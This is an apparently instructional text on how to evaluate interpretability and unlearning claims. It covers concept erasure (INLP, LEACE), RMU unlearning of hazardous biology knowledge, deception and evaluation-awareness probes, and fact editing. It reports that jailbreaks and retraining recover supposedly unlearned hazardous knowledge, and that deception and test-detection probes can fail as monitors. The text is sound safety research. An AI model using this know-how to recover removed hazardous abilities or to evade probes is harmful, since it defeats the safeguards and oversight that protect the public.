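A developer who says a model can no longer explain how to make a pathogen is making a worst-case claim, so a single working answer refutes it. Evidence for removal comes at three levels, each harder to reach than the last.

| Level | What the evidence shows | How to test it | Who may still get the ability back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ablation lowers performance on average | Ask the same questions with and without the ablation | Anyone who asks differently |
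| 2 | No alternative route restores the ability while the weights stay the same | Have people try other wordings, formats and languages, and look for the concept elsewhere in the model | Anyone who can train the model further |
| 3 | The ability stays gone after further training | Retrain on related material that doesn't contain the answers | Only someone who teaches the model afresh |

An ordinary necessity test reaches only level 1. It compares average scores on questions the researcher chose, in one format, on a network with fixed weights. A drop in those scores may show something about how the model works, but it doesn't show what happens on other questions or after more training. Suppose either A or B can produce C, as in an OR gate, and A is ablated. A level 1 test measures how often C still appears on the test prompts. A level 2 test checks whether any prompt can activate B, and a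 level 3 test checks whether training could repair A or build a new input.

Ablation is an extra step in the software that runs the model, so anyone who holds the weights can leave it out. A developer can instead build ablation into the weights by multiplying every matrix that writes into the residual stream by I − vvᵀ, so that none of them can write along v, but the model may still carry the same knowledge along other directions.

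### Erasing a concept at one point in the model

To find out whether other routes exist, a researcher first has to remove the concept completely from one place. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe for the concept.
2. Project the activations onto the probe's nullspace, so that every activation gets the same score from that probe.
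3. Train a new probe on the projected activations.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common class.

Multiplying the projections gives a single matrix that erases the concept. Jiang uses a similar procedure, refitting probes and deleting what they detect.

INLP often deletes far more than it needs to. In the earlier worked example, with a mean difference of (1, 1), the first probe finds the discriminant (1, 25). After INLP projects that out, a new probe still scores about 0.75, so a second round removes the only direction left in the two-dimensional activation. Projecting out the mean difference would have stopped linear probes from reading the concept in one step and kept the other direction. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that, for gender in word vectors, one projection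 along the mean difference protected about as well against linear probes as 35 rounds of INLP.

### What LEACE guarantees

One step can be enough because of a theorem in *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023). No linear predictor can beat a constant guess under any convex loss, such as the logarithmic penalty used to train logistic regression, if and only if every class has the same average activation. Equal averages are sufficient because, by Jensen's inequality, a linear predictor's expected loss is at least the loss it would have if every activation were replaced by its class average. If those averages are all equal, the predictor would then give the same output for every example, so it cannot beat a constant guess.

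Many transformations make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least, as measured by the mean squared distance. It whitens the activations (rescales them so that they vary equally in all directions), finds the part that varies with the concept, converts that part back to the original units, and subtracts it. For a concept with two classes, this reduces to

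h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·Δμ)] Δμ

where w is the discriminant Σ⁻¹Δμ and μ is the average activation. LEACE therefore reads the concept with the best linear detector and subtracts what it reads along the mean difference.

Suppose the overall average in the worked example is (0, 0) and an activation is (1.5, 0.5). Its score on the discriminant w = (1, 25) is 14, and w·Δμ is 26. LEACE therefore subtracts 14/26 ≈ 0.54 from each coordinate, which leaves (0.96, −0.04). Ordinary ablation of the mean difference subtracts 1 from each coordinate, which leaves (0.5, −0.5). Both methods make the class averages equal, but with classes of equal size, the mean squared change is 0.58 for LEACE and 1.02 for ordinary ablation.

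The guarantee covers only linear readers, and the later layers of a language model are not linear. Suppose a concept is present whenever two coordinates have the same sign, and all four combinations of signs are equally common. Both class averages are zero, so LEACE changes nothing, but the sign of the coordinates' product always shows whether the concept is present. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no method can block every non-linear reader without damaging the activations, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

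*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can also rank examples well after a perfect erasure. For example, a score might always be 0 when the concept is absent, and when it is present, be 1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the other 10%. The average score is 0 in both groups, but the AUROC is 0.9. Convex losses penalize the rare −9 so heavily that no linear predictor gains by using the score, but someone who only needs a ranking can still use it.

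The guarantee holds only for the data used to compute the averages, and only at the layer where the erasure takes place. New kinds of text may have different class averages, and a later layer may recompute the concept.

### Amnesic probing

Erasing a concept doesn't by itself show whether a model needs it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) erased grammatical properties from the final layer of BERT, an early language model, and measured how well it could still predict words. BERT's input included the word it was predicting, so its accuracy before erasure was about 94%.

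| Property erased | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before | Word accuracy after | Word accuracy after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical role in the sentence | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Probes could read phrase boundaries well, but erasing that information did not reduce the model's performance. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not predict how much erasing a property reduced performance. Erasing parts of speech reduced performance much more than the random control did. In the sentences the researchers inspected, it changed the model's predictions from "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final".

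The last row shows the method's weakness. INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions of BERT's activations, and removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the model back the erased labels and retrained its output layer. Accuracy returned to 97% for parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical role, so erasing grammatical role had also destroyed other information.

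Concept erasure should be complete, removing everything about the concept, and selective, leaving everything else intact. Incomplete erasure makes the concept look less important than it is, because the model can still use what remains. Erasure that also removes other information makes the concept look more important than it is, because the model loses things it needed for other reasons. A team that wants to remove knowledge of pathogens faces the same tension, since much of that knowledge overlaps with what a model needs to explain vaccines.

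The choice of erasure method can change the conclusion. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with 18 classes, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a probe could still predict the part of speech. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions, and a linear probe could no longer predict it. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, which would suggest that BERT uses parts of speech there. LEACE did little damage before layer 8 and the most at layer 11.

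### Many directions, and later layers that repair

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) used INLP to count deception directions. They had language models argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions, and trained a probe to tell the two kinds of argument apart. They then projected out the probe's direction, trained a new probe, and repeated the process. New probes could still tell the arguments apart for about 20 rounds in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, and for nearly 100 rounds in two models with 7 and 14 billion.

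If later layers can read deception from any of these directions, ablating only the first may remove very little. But the count can overstate how many directions must be removed, because INLP may need many rounds where the mean difference needs one, as the worked example shows. Boxo and colleagues measured only probe accuracy and did not ablate the directions while the models were writing, so nobody knows how many of them affect behaviour. The "deception" was also a wrong argument that the model wrote on request.

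Even if a concept is completely erased at one layer, later layers may reconstruct it from the other information they receive. Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time and trained new probes on the layers above. After erasure in any of the first seven layers, the new probes lost only 6 to 13 percentage points compared with probes on the intact model. After erasure in later layers, they lost 17 to 46 points. The pattern was roughly the opposite when the word was masked. This reconstruction differs from the backup heads described earlier, which take over a task when the usual component fails.

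Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, observed both a rebuilt signal and an alternative route in Pythia-70M, a small model that can recite software licences. They trained a probe to tell memorised passages from paraphrases the model had not memorised, and tested it on new passages. They then subtracted how well a probe could tell two unmemorised paraphrases apart, to allow for differences in wording. Projecting out the probe's direction at the fourth layer cut this difference from 0.64 to 0.16 at that layer, but part of it had returned by the sixth. The model still recited the memorised passages, and each word piece in them became, on average, at most 11% less likely.

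One way to counter repair is to erase the concept at every layer, which Belrose and colleagues call concept scrubbing. They fit LEACE at the first layer, pass the erased activations to the second, fit LEACE again there, and continue to the last layer. Fitting all the layers on the intact model might not work, because each erasure changes what the later layers receive. In LLaMA 7B, scrubbing parts of speech raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. A cruder eraser raised the loss to 3.24, so a study using only that eraser would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

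Scrubbing prevents later layers from restoring a linear representation of the concept, but the model could still use the concept through non-linear representations. Scrubbing also provides no evidence about level 3. Belrose and colleagues leave open whether a model would learn to get around the erasure with further training by encoding the concept non-linearly.

### A worked example: unlearning hazardous knowledge

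Most attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from language models change the weights instead of ablating a direction, but the three levels apply equally to them. The best-known method is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced an early version in *The WMDP Benchmark*, along with four-option multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. Guessing scores 25% on these questions.

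The method trains the model on two kinds of text at once. On hazardous text, it pushes the activations at one layer a fixed distance along a chosen vector u, and on ordinary text it keeps them where they were. If h₀ is the original activation and h the new one, training minimises

‖h − (h₀ + cu)‖² on hazardous text + α‖h − h₀‖² on ordinary text

The constant c sets the size of the push, and α sets the weight given to ordinary text. Training changes only three layers. Li and colleagues first built u from the difference between the model's activations when it was told it was a novice and when it was told it was an expert. Later versions mostly use a random vector for u. The push is thought to mask the signals that later layers need to produce an answer.

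Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, applied a variant with a fixed random vector to Zephyr-7B. Its score on the biology and security questions fell from 54.4% to 26.5%. As a share of the original score above chance, the loss is

(54.4 − 26.5) / (54.4 − 25) = 27.9 / 29.4 ≈ 95%

The score on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, fell only from 58.4% to 56.4%. Li and colleagues had found similar results with the first version, which lowered Zephyr's score from 65.5% to 29.3% in biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% in computer security. At level 1, these results are excellent and fairly selective.

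They also show that a level 1 result is weak evidence of where the knowledge was. A random vector presumably doesn't represent pathogens, yet pushing activations along it removed nearly all the measured knowledge. Dang and colleagues also trained Zephyr to remove the component along a *truthfulness* direction from its activations on hazardous text. The hazard score fell to 32.9%, losing 73% of its margin above chance, although general performance suffered more. Someone who saw only those numbers might conclude that the direction had carried the hazardous knowledge. When Dang and colleagues added or ablated concept directions only at inference, the hazard score either stayed the same or fell together with the MMLU score.

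#### Level 2: other ways in

Li and colleagues also tested the altered model with linear probes, which could not recover the hazardous knowledge. However, *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) points out that people have since extracted such knowledge from RMU models with handmade jailbreaks, even though those models had held up well against many automated attacks. The probe result is therefore weaker level 2 evidence than it seems, because a probe can only find what is in the activations it reads, and a different prompt produces different activations.

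In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) report that three unlearned versions of Zephyr regained the original model's accuracy when their later layers received activations from that model. Sharma and Trivedi caution that the knowledge may have come from the original model.

#### Level 3: what retraining brings back

When a model is retrained to test whether knowledge was removed, it may learn the answers again if the retraining data contain them. Deeb and Roger avoid this by using facts where knowing one doesn't help in guessing another, such as the years of unrelated events. They make the model unlearn all the facts, split the facts at random into two sets, retrain the model on one set and test it on the other. Any fact that returns in the second set must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

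Their definition of removal is strict. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the true answer had been 1949, the weights after a successful unlearning would be no different, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ the trained weights, U the unlearning method, and I the mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity tells you nothing about the other.

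They tested RMU and two other methods on Llama 3 8B, using events and their dates, general exam questions, and a filtered version of the hazardous questions. After retraining, the unlearned models scored at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining. The Zephyr model that Li and colleagues had released also regained most of its lost accuracy. Stronger unlearning did not prevent this recovery. In one RMU run, unlearning reduced accuracy on unrelated questions to 25%, but retraining still recovered the forgotten dates.

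The 88% is a ratio of raw scores, so it is higher than the ratio of scores above chance. If the original model scores 54.4%, then 88% of that is 47.9%, and the ratio of the two scores above chance is about 78%. A model that knew nothing would still have a raw ratio of 46% by guessing. Even measured above chance, the methods had hidden most of the knowledge rather than removed it.

Two checks make this result more convincing. In the first, Deeb and Roger ran the retraining on a model that had never seen a set of invented birthdays. The model reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the held-out birthdays, so the retraining taught it very little. In the second, a positive control, they taught a model the birthdays in a way that stored them in its first half, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%, so the test detects knowledge known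 to be there.

A pass would be less conclusive than a failure, because a method could hide every fact in a different part of the network, and retraining on some facts might then not uncover the others. Birthdays were also a poor substitute for real knowledge, because two of the three methods resisted recovery well on facts that the model had only just learned. Deeb and Roger therefore recommend testing on knowledge from pretraining.

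The design doesn't work for skills, because nobody can divide a skill such as writing code into two halves where learning one doesn't help a model learn the other. The usual alternative is to measure how quickly a model relearns the skill, but fast relearning is hard to interpret without a comparable model that never had the skill.

### When the output forgets and the representation doesn't

Retraining can reveal that a model kept some knowledge, but only by restoring it. Two groups in 2026 looked directly for the remaining knowledge. Rupa and Andy trained a small network to recall one inserted sentence, then applied five unlearning methods. Four stopped the recall, but after all five, a probe could still distinguish the sentence from a control with perfect accuracy. This result is hard to interpret because they also report that a probe trained on a single pair of texts always scores perfectly,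 just by distinguishing their words.

A version with nine memorised sentences gives better evidence. The researchers trained the network to imitate a teacher that had never memorised the sentences. The network's probability of recalling them fell from nearly 1 to about 3 in 100,000, and its general performance matched the teacher's. The probe's accuracy was still 0.92 on this network, and at most 0.66 on the teacher. The two networks therefore produced nearly the same output but had different internal representations.

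The remaining signal may not be usable knowledge, however. The probe detects a mark that memorisation leaves on activations, not the text itself. In Pythia-70M, part of the signal doesn't depend on memorisation, since an untrained copy of the model had an average advantage of 0.19, compared with 0.32 for the trained one. Rupa and Andy suggest combining their audit with attempts to extract the text, which would show how much risk the remaining signal carries.

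Their most useful warning is that a probe's low accuracy after erasure doesn't show that the information is gone. They trained one model to remove the signal that their probe relied on, and a fresh probe then classified every held-out passage wrongly. Its accuracy was 0%, but reversing its answers would have made them all correct, so the information was still there. Auditors should therefore report whichever is larger, the accuracy or one minus the accuracy, and compare it with results on shuffled labels.

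Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, compared unlearned image classifiers with ten classifiers trained from scratch without the forgotten class. Three of the unlearning methods reduced accuracy on that class to 0% while keeping it above 97% on the other classes. The retrained classifiers' representations of the forgotten class had an average similarity of 0.80 to one another, on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity to the retrained classifiers was 0.09, 0.52 and 0.60 for the three unlearned classifiers, and 0.58 for the original classifier before unlearning.

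Retrained models are a good comparison because they never learned the class. But a low similarity to them doesn't prove that information remains in the unlearned model. The classifier with a similarity of 0.09 had changed a great deal, but differently from how retraining would have changed it. Relearning tests address the safety question more directly, and in those tests Yong and colleagues found that the mismatch with retrained models went with faster recovery of the forgotten class.

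### What has held up better

The methods that fail at level 3 generally start from a network that has the knowledge and change it as little as possible. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied the alternative in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, using two-layer networks small enough that they could read the knowledge directly from the weights. They trained each network to recognise several logical clauses, then tried to make it forget one.

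Gradient ascent runs training backwards on the unwanted clause. The task-vector method subtracts the change in weights that extra training on the clause produces. Distillation trains a student network to imitate the original using only examples that don't involve the clause. The table shows how often each network regained a recognition rate of at least 80% on the forgotten clause within 60 passes through the retraining data.

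| Method | Retrained on other clauses only | Retrained on all clauses | Retrained on the forgotten clause only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 46% of runs | every run | every run |
| Task vector | 83% of runs | every run | every run |
| Distillation | never | never | every run |

After gradient ascent and task vectors, the weights for the forgotten clause still pointed in almost exactly the same direction as before. Retraining mostly moved them straight back toward their original values, even when the data didn't contain the clause. The student's weights were unrelated to the original network's, so it had no earlier weights for the clause that retraining could restore.

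Rupa and Andy's result shows that imitation isn't enough by itself. Their student had apparently memorised the sentences before it began to copy the teacher, and the important difference is probably that the students in the toy networks never learned the clause. The equivalent for a large model is to filter the dangerous material out of the training data before training. Deeb and Roger consider this impractical for repairing an existing model because it means repeating the entire pretraining, but a developer about to train a new model has to do the pretraining anyway.

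Filtering also has limits. A filter misses some documents, a capable model may work out some missing facts from those that remain, and someone can still supply the material later. The students in the toy experiment learned the forgotten clause in every run once they saw examples of it, although they took longer than the other networks. These networks have two layers and learn artificial rules, so the experiment is better evidence for why ordinary unlearning fails than for how frontier models would behave.

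### When hiding the knowledge is enough

A developer might argue that this standard is too strict for a model that users can reach only through a company's interface. Those users can't retrain the model or edit its activations, so it may not matter whether its weights still contain the knowledge. Li and colleagues chose to score the model's answers with this situation in mind. Deeb and Roger partly agree with the argument, and say that safety may require only that the information be hard enough to access.

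The reply is correct but limited, so a developer who keeps control of the weights needs level 2, not level 3. Level 2 is still demanding. Deeb and Roger prefer the stricter standard because researchers have repeatedly overestimated how well models resist jailbreaks, as happened with RMU. The relevant evidence is how well skilled people can defeat the unlearning when they know about it and have time to try.

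Hidden knowledge can also come back without an attacker. Rupa and Andy cite earlier findings that harmless further training, or storing the weights with less precision, can restore content that unlearning seemed to have removed. A company therefore has to repeat the level 2 tests each time it updates or compresses its model. If it lets customers fine-tune the model, it needs level 3 evidence for that service, because some users can then alter the weights. A company that publishes the weights also needs level 3 evidence, and it can't take the weights back if the knowledge turns out to be recoverable.

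## Checking published claims against their evidence

Most people who read that a direction "detects deception" or "controls refusal" will never rerun the experiment. They can still check in a few minutes whether the experiment supports the sentence:

1. Find the verb in the claim, such as "detects", "encodes", "controls" or "removes".
2. Find the experiment behind it. Look for the data, the intervention (if there was one) and what the researchers measured.
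3. Name the gap between the two. The experiment may be of the wrong kind, as when a probe's accuracy backs a claim about control. It may also cover too few kinds of input, or leave a rival explanation standing.
4. Name the cheapest test that would close the gap.

| Verb | What would support it | What papers often offer | Cheapest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects | Scores that separate the classes on data from new sources | AUROC on random held-out examples | Score one dataset in which the label and the suspected confound disagree |
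| Encodes, represents | Evidence that the model uses the information | A probe's accuracy | Ablate the direction and some random ones |
| Controls | Changed text on new prompts | A shift in the probability of one word | Generate a few dozen replies with the direction and with control directions, and read them |
| Removes | An ability that stays gone under attack and retraining | A lower score on the original questions | Retrain on half the facts and test on the other half |
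| Stores | Edits that work at the named place and fail elsewhere | Patching that restores an answer | Make the same edit at other layers |

Evidence can fall short of a claim that a method "controls" or "removes" something. In past cases, steering changed a readout but not the model's own text, and a little retraining reversed unlearning.

Which gap between a claim and its evidence matters depends on what the reader wants to do. Suppose the claim in an abstract is that layer 20 "encodes deception", and the evidence is a probe with an AUROC of 0.97 on a random fifth of one role-play dataset. A team that wants a monitor should run the probe on somebody else's dataset, while one that wants to suppress deception needs an ablation. If nobody plans to use the direction, the easiest fix is to write "is decodable from" instead of "encodes".

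Claims tend to get stronger when other people repeat them, so checking them fairly means comparing the original wording with the wording in later citations.

Software can do part of this work. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to check an explanation of a circuit for explicit evidence on each point of a list. Such a tool can detect a missing control. Judging whether a control was any good is harder, and judgments differ a lot between language models even on how strong a claim is.

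### An audit of fifty papers

Joshi and colleagues audited 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models. They scored each claim's method and wording separately on Pearl's scale, where 1 is association, 2 is intervention and 3 is counterfactual. A claim had a gap if its wording scored higher than its method. Probing scores 1 and "encodes" scores 3, so a paper that probes a layer and reports that the model encodes plurals has a gap of 2. Patching scores 2, but calling the result "the circuit" scores 3, because "the" suggests that there is no other circuit.

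One claim rested on conceptual analysis and had no method to score. The other 185 came out as follows:

| Gap | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 46.5% |
| One level | 76 | 41.1% |
| Two levels | 23 | 12.4% |

Of the claims, 99 (53.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 63%) can be read as stronger than the evidence supports. The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as in the rest of the papers (52.9%). The discussion is therefore often worded as strongly as the abstract, so readers have to check the description of the experiment.

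The "about half" figure is uncertain, though. Claude Opus 4.5 did the original scoring with human oversight, and seven language models, including Opus, then scored the same claims again. Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.66 for the method, 0.56 for the wording and 0.56 for the gap. Joshi and colleagues had set a threshold of 0.6 in advance for the method and wording scores, and the wording scores fell below it. All seven models agreed on the wording of only 34.4% of the claims. DeepSeek V3 found a gap in 34.4% of claims and Mistral Large in 65.6%. Even Opus found a gap in only 41.9% when it worked from a fixed prompt.

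Much of the trouble comes from words like "encodes", which the audit's codebook puts at the counterfactual level. But the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer other researchers, in the same appendix, gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. A probing paper that uses the word therefore has a two-level gap under the codebook and none under the checklist. The codebook also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted as "encodes". Reclassifying 12 claims whose gap came only from a definite article or a customary verb lowered the rate to 47.0%.

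Joshi and colleagues conclude that the field lacks a shared vocabulary, and they ask readers not to cite the rate as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy. That seems right, since one of their own examples of inflated language is a paper whose findings several groups have replicated. But an audit of wording can't show that findings are reliable either. They also recorded which findings had held up in replications, and their analysis script includes a comparison of those results with the gaps, but they had switched that comparison off.

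A direction chosen for a safety system will fail in the same way whether "controls" was a bold claim or just loose wording. Papers on applied systems had the lowest average gap rate (0.35, against 0.64 for papers on circuits). Joshi and colleagues single out the Gemini monitoring paper by Kramár and colleagues as a good example because it describes what the probes did and makes no claims about the model's inner workings.

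### Evaluation awareness or benchmark layout?

In research on evaluation awareness, the name of a probe often implies a claim about what it detects. Researchers train a linear classifier to tell benchmark questions from ordinary user requests, and describe what it detects as awareness of being tested. The experiment shows that the two sets of prompts produce different activations, but the prompts differ in much besides their purpose. Benchmark questions follow fixed templates, often with lettered options, while user requests have no set format.

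Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two explanations with a two-by-two design. Each prompt was either a test or a real request, and was either laid out like a benchmark or written in free form. The table shows how often two probes at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled prompts in each of the four groups "evaluation".

| Prompts | Purpose | Format | Standard probe | Paired probe |
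|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from three benchmarks | Test | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| User requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations | Request | Free form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Request | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogue | Test | Free form | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The standard probe was trained on the top two groups, where format and purpose always agree, so its training data did not distinguish between detecting format and detecting purpose. The paired probe was trained on all four groups, where a probe that used only format would be right about half the time.

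The evidence against the standard probe is good. Devbunova matched the lengths of the prompts in its two training groups. When requests were rewritten in a formal, academic tone without a template, the probe labelled almost none of them as evaluation, so it was responding to layout rather than style. The language model that did the rewriting had also answered some of the questions. The probe flagged 55% to 70% of the rewritten requests with those answers left in, and about 94% with them removed.

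The evidence for the paired probe is weaker. The standard probe's 94.5% was measured on a kind of prompt it had never seen, whereas the paired probe's 7.2% was measured on a random held-out fifth of its own sources. Each group of prompts also came from a different source, so the paired probe could have learned to recognise four collections of text without learning anything about purpose. The free-form tests are a doubtful stand-in because each is a single line of conversation with no question attached, which hardly counts as a test. These lines were also shorter than the other prompts, and Devbunova describes them as an approximation.

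The easiest way to settle this is to try the probes on free-form test prompts from a new source, and Devbunova nearly did this. Neither probe labelled any of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as evaluation. A plain harmful request may contain no sign that it is a test, so the probes weren't necessarily wrong. Still, the result doesn't support the conclusion that the paired probe learned the underlying concept.

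The results above come from one model. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (June 2026) tested a wider range of open models on the same four groups, as part of a study of 37 models. They first asked the models whether a transcript came from an evaluation. The best AUROC was 0.714 on ordinary transcripts but only 0.622 on the two-by-two data. Gemma-2-9B's chat version fell from 0.676 to 0.508, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 0.644 to 0.491. The format problem therefore affects models' own answers too.

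Their probe evidence does not settle whether models carry a "format-invariant" signal, as they conclude. They base this on a probe that kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on rewritten prompts, but that result covers one model. The rewrites also add the same instructions to every prompt, so any difference in wording between the two classes remains. On the two-by-two data, mean-difference probes for ten Gemma models reached between 0.63 and 0.75 at each model's best layer, and averaged between 0.46 and 0.60 across layers. The 0.98 came from a logistic-regression probe, and running that probe on the two-by-two data would be an easy way to test whether the signal is independent of format.

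Another approach is to match the training prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built its direction from 16 pairs of prompts that share a task, style, length and topic and differ only in wording that suggests a test or a real user. This controls for layout during training. But the four test sets were a collection of real conversations and three benchmarks, so layout still varied with purpose in the test.

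Donnelly and colleagues had a better measure to test against, because their model marks its replies when it recognises an evaluation. Four directions built from contrasting prompts predicted the mark with median AUROCs of only 0.45 to 0.56 across four benchmarks. One of them reached 0.931 on a set of reasoning problems but fell below chance on real conversations, so reporting only the reasoning problems would have made it look like an excellent detector.

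Devbunova traces the overclaim to the original researchers, who tested their probes on new datasets, but ones in which the test prompts still looked like tests. Citing Devbunova as proof that models lack evaluation awareness would be an overclaim in the other direction, since Devbunova states explicitly that the paper does not show this.

### Finding truth without labels

An older case began with a clever way around the labelling problem. People can't label what a model believes, so Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed looking for a direction that behaves as truth should. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once answered yes and once answered no. After subtracting the average activation of each version, it trains a linear probe to give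 each version a probability of being true, p₊ and p₋, by minimising

[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term penalizes the probe when the two probabilities don't add up to 1. The second pushes the probabilities away from 0.5, because a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything would satisfy the first.

Averaged over ten datasets and five models, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When a prompt full of wrong answers lowered one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, the method's accuracy held steady. These results support a claim about accuracy. The paper also made a stronger claim, that few other features of a language model would be as consistent as truth, so a consistent direction probably represents what the model knows.

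In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues refuted that claim with a two-line proof. Any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z, can be written as a value h of 1 or 0. If p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h, the first term is (h − h)² = 0, and the second is 0 because one of the two probabilities is 0. Every such property therefore achieves a perfect score, even if it has nothing to do with truth.

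The proof shows only that such probes exist. A linear probe may not be able to express them, and training may not find them. So Farquhar and colleagues ran a simple test, adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt about a movie review. In a model with 70 billion parameters, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many of the probes separated the two words perfectly. When the prompt included the opinion of someone called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion regardless of the review.

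The more lasting part of the objection is that opinions are common in real text, unlike "Banana" endings, and a model that can simulate many people will represent many consistent sets of beliefs. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann also found that the method sometimes learned features uncorrelated with truth, and argued that consistency alone can't guarantee that the method finds truth.

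The original procedure removes the most prominent difference between the two versions and assumes that the next most prominent one is knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar activations and normalises each group separately, so that a distractor like "Banana" no longer dominates, but this doesn't solve the problem of Alice. Most deception probes in use today rely on labels instead, which brings back the difficulty of knowing what a model believes.

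Burns and colleagues overclaimed by treating consistency as if it identified knowledge. But they did not claim to have built a lie detector, and they wrote that they had not tested the method on lying or deception because they knew of no suitable test. People in AI safety who hoped the method would soon expose deceptive models went beyond what the paper claimed.

### Where a fact passes and where to edit it

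Kevin Meng and colleagues, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), asked where a language model stores a fact such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They added noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer answered correctly, then restored one activation at a time to see which brought the answer back. Restoring activations in certain middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, had the most effect. The researchers then changed the weights of one of these layers, and the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

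Meng and colleagues showed directly that editing that layer worked. The claim that it worked *because* the fact is stored there was an inference from the restoration experiment, which is a form of denoising. As in the "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, a successful restoration may only mean that the information passes through that point.

The easiest test is to make the same edit somewhere else. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) did this and found that edits could succeed at layers where the restoration experiment had shown little effect. How strongly a layer restored a fact barely predicted how well an edit there would work. The paper also tried other kinds of edit, including erasing and amplifying facts. For one kind, the restoration results were somewhat informative, but knowing which layer was edited predicted success far better.

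The two findings are compatible. Facts may well pass through the middle layers, and a strong enough edit at another layer can still override them. Meng and colleagues overclaimed only mildly, by suggesting that the edit worked because of where it was made. It is a larger mistake to use a map of where information passes as a guide to where to change it. In safety work, that would mean deleting hazardous knowledge from the layer the map highlights and assuming that none remains in the rest of the model.

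Joshi and colleagues describe the same habit in another paper, which they do not name. After tracing and editing facts in a model, the researchers wrote in one place that the model "stores" them and in another that certain components "mediate" its predictions. Such experiments support only the claim about mediation.

### Three passed tests and a failed transfer

Each claim so far relied on one kind of evidence when it needed another. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) asked whether several kinds together are enough. Quirke studied attention heads, which move information between tokens, in three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and tested whether a head that seems to select an operation, such as addition, can carry that operation into another prompt.

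The clearest example comes from questions about clock times in Qwen2.5-7B.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Ablation | Removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, and by at most 0.486 on other kinds of question |
| Decoding | A simple classifier could read the kind of question from the selected heads in Qwen with an accuracy of 0.77 to 0.91 |
| Repair | Restoring the leading head's own activation over the prompt undid 82% of the damage from ablating it |
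| Transfer | Moving its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209 |

Quirke's control shows that the fourth row does not confirm that the head selects the operation, which many papers would conclude from the third row alone. Quirke inserted an activation from another prompt that asked for the same operation as the target. That activation had no different operation to carry over, yet it raised the corresponding score by 1.338. The insertion therefore transferred something broad about the prompt, not addition itself.

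Quirke's table of representative results lists eight heads or groups of heads that passed the first three tests, but none passed the fourth. Some transfers had almost no effect, some pushed the answer the wrong way, and the rest did no better than their controls. In a separate experiment, Quirke added a direction for the inner operation in problems like (a + b) × c. The operation was easy to decode, but the model never switched to the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way.

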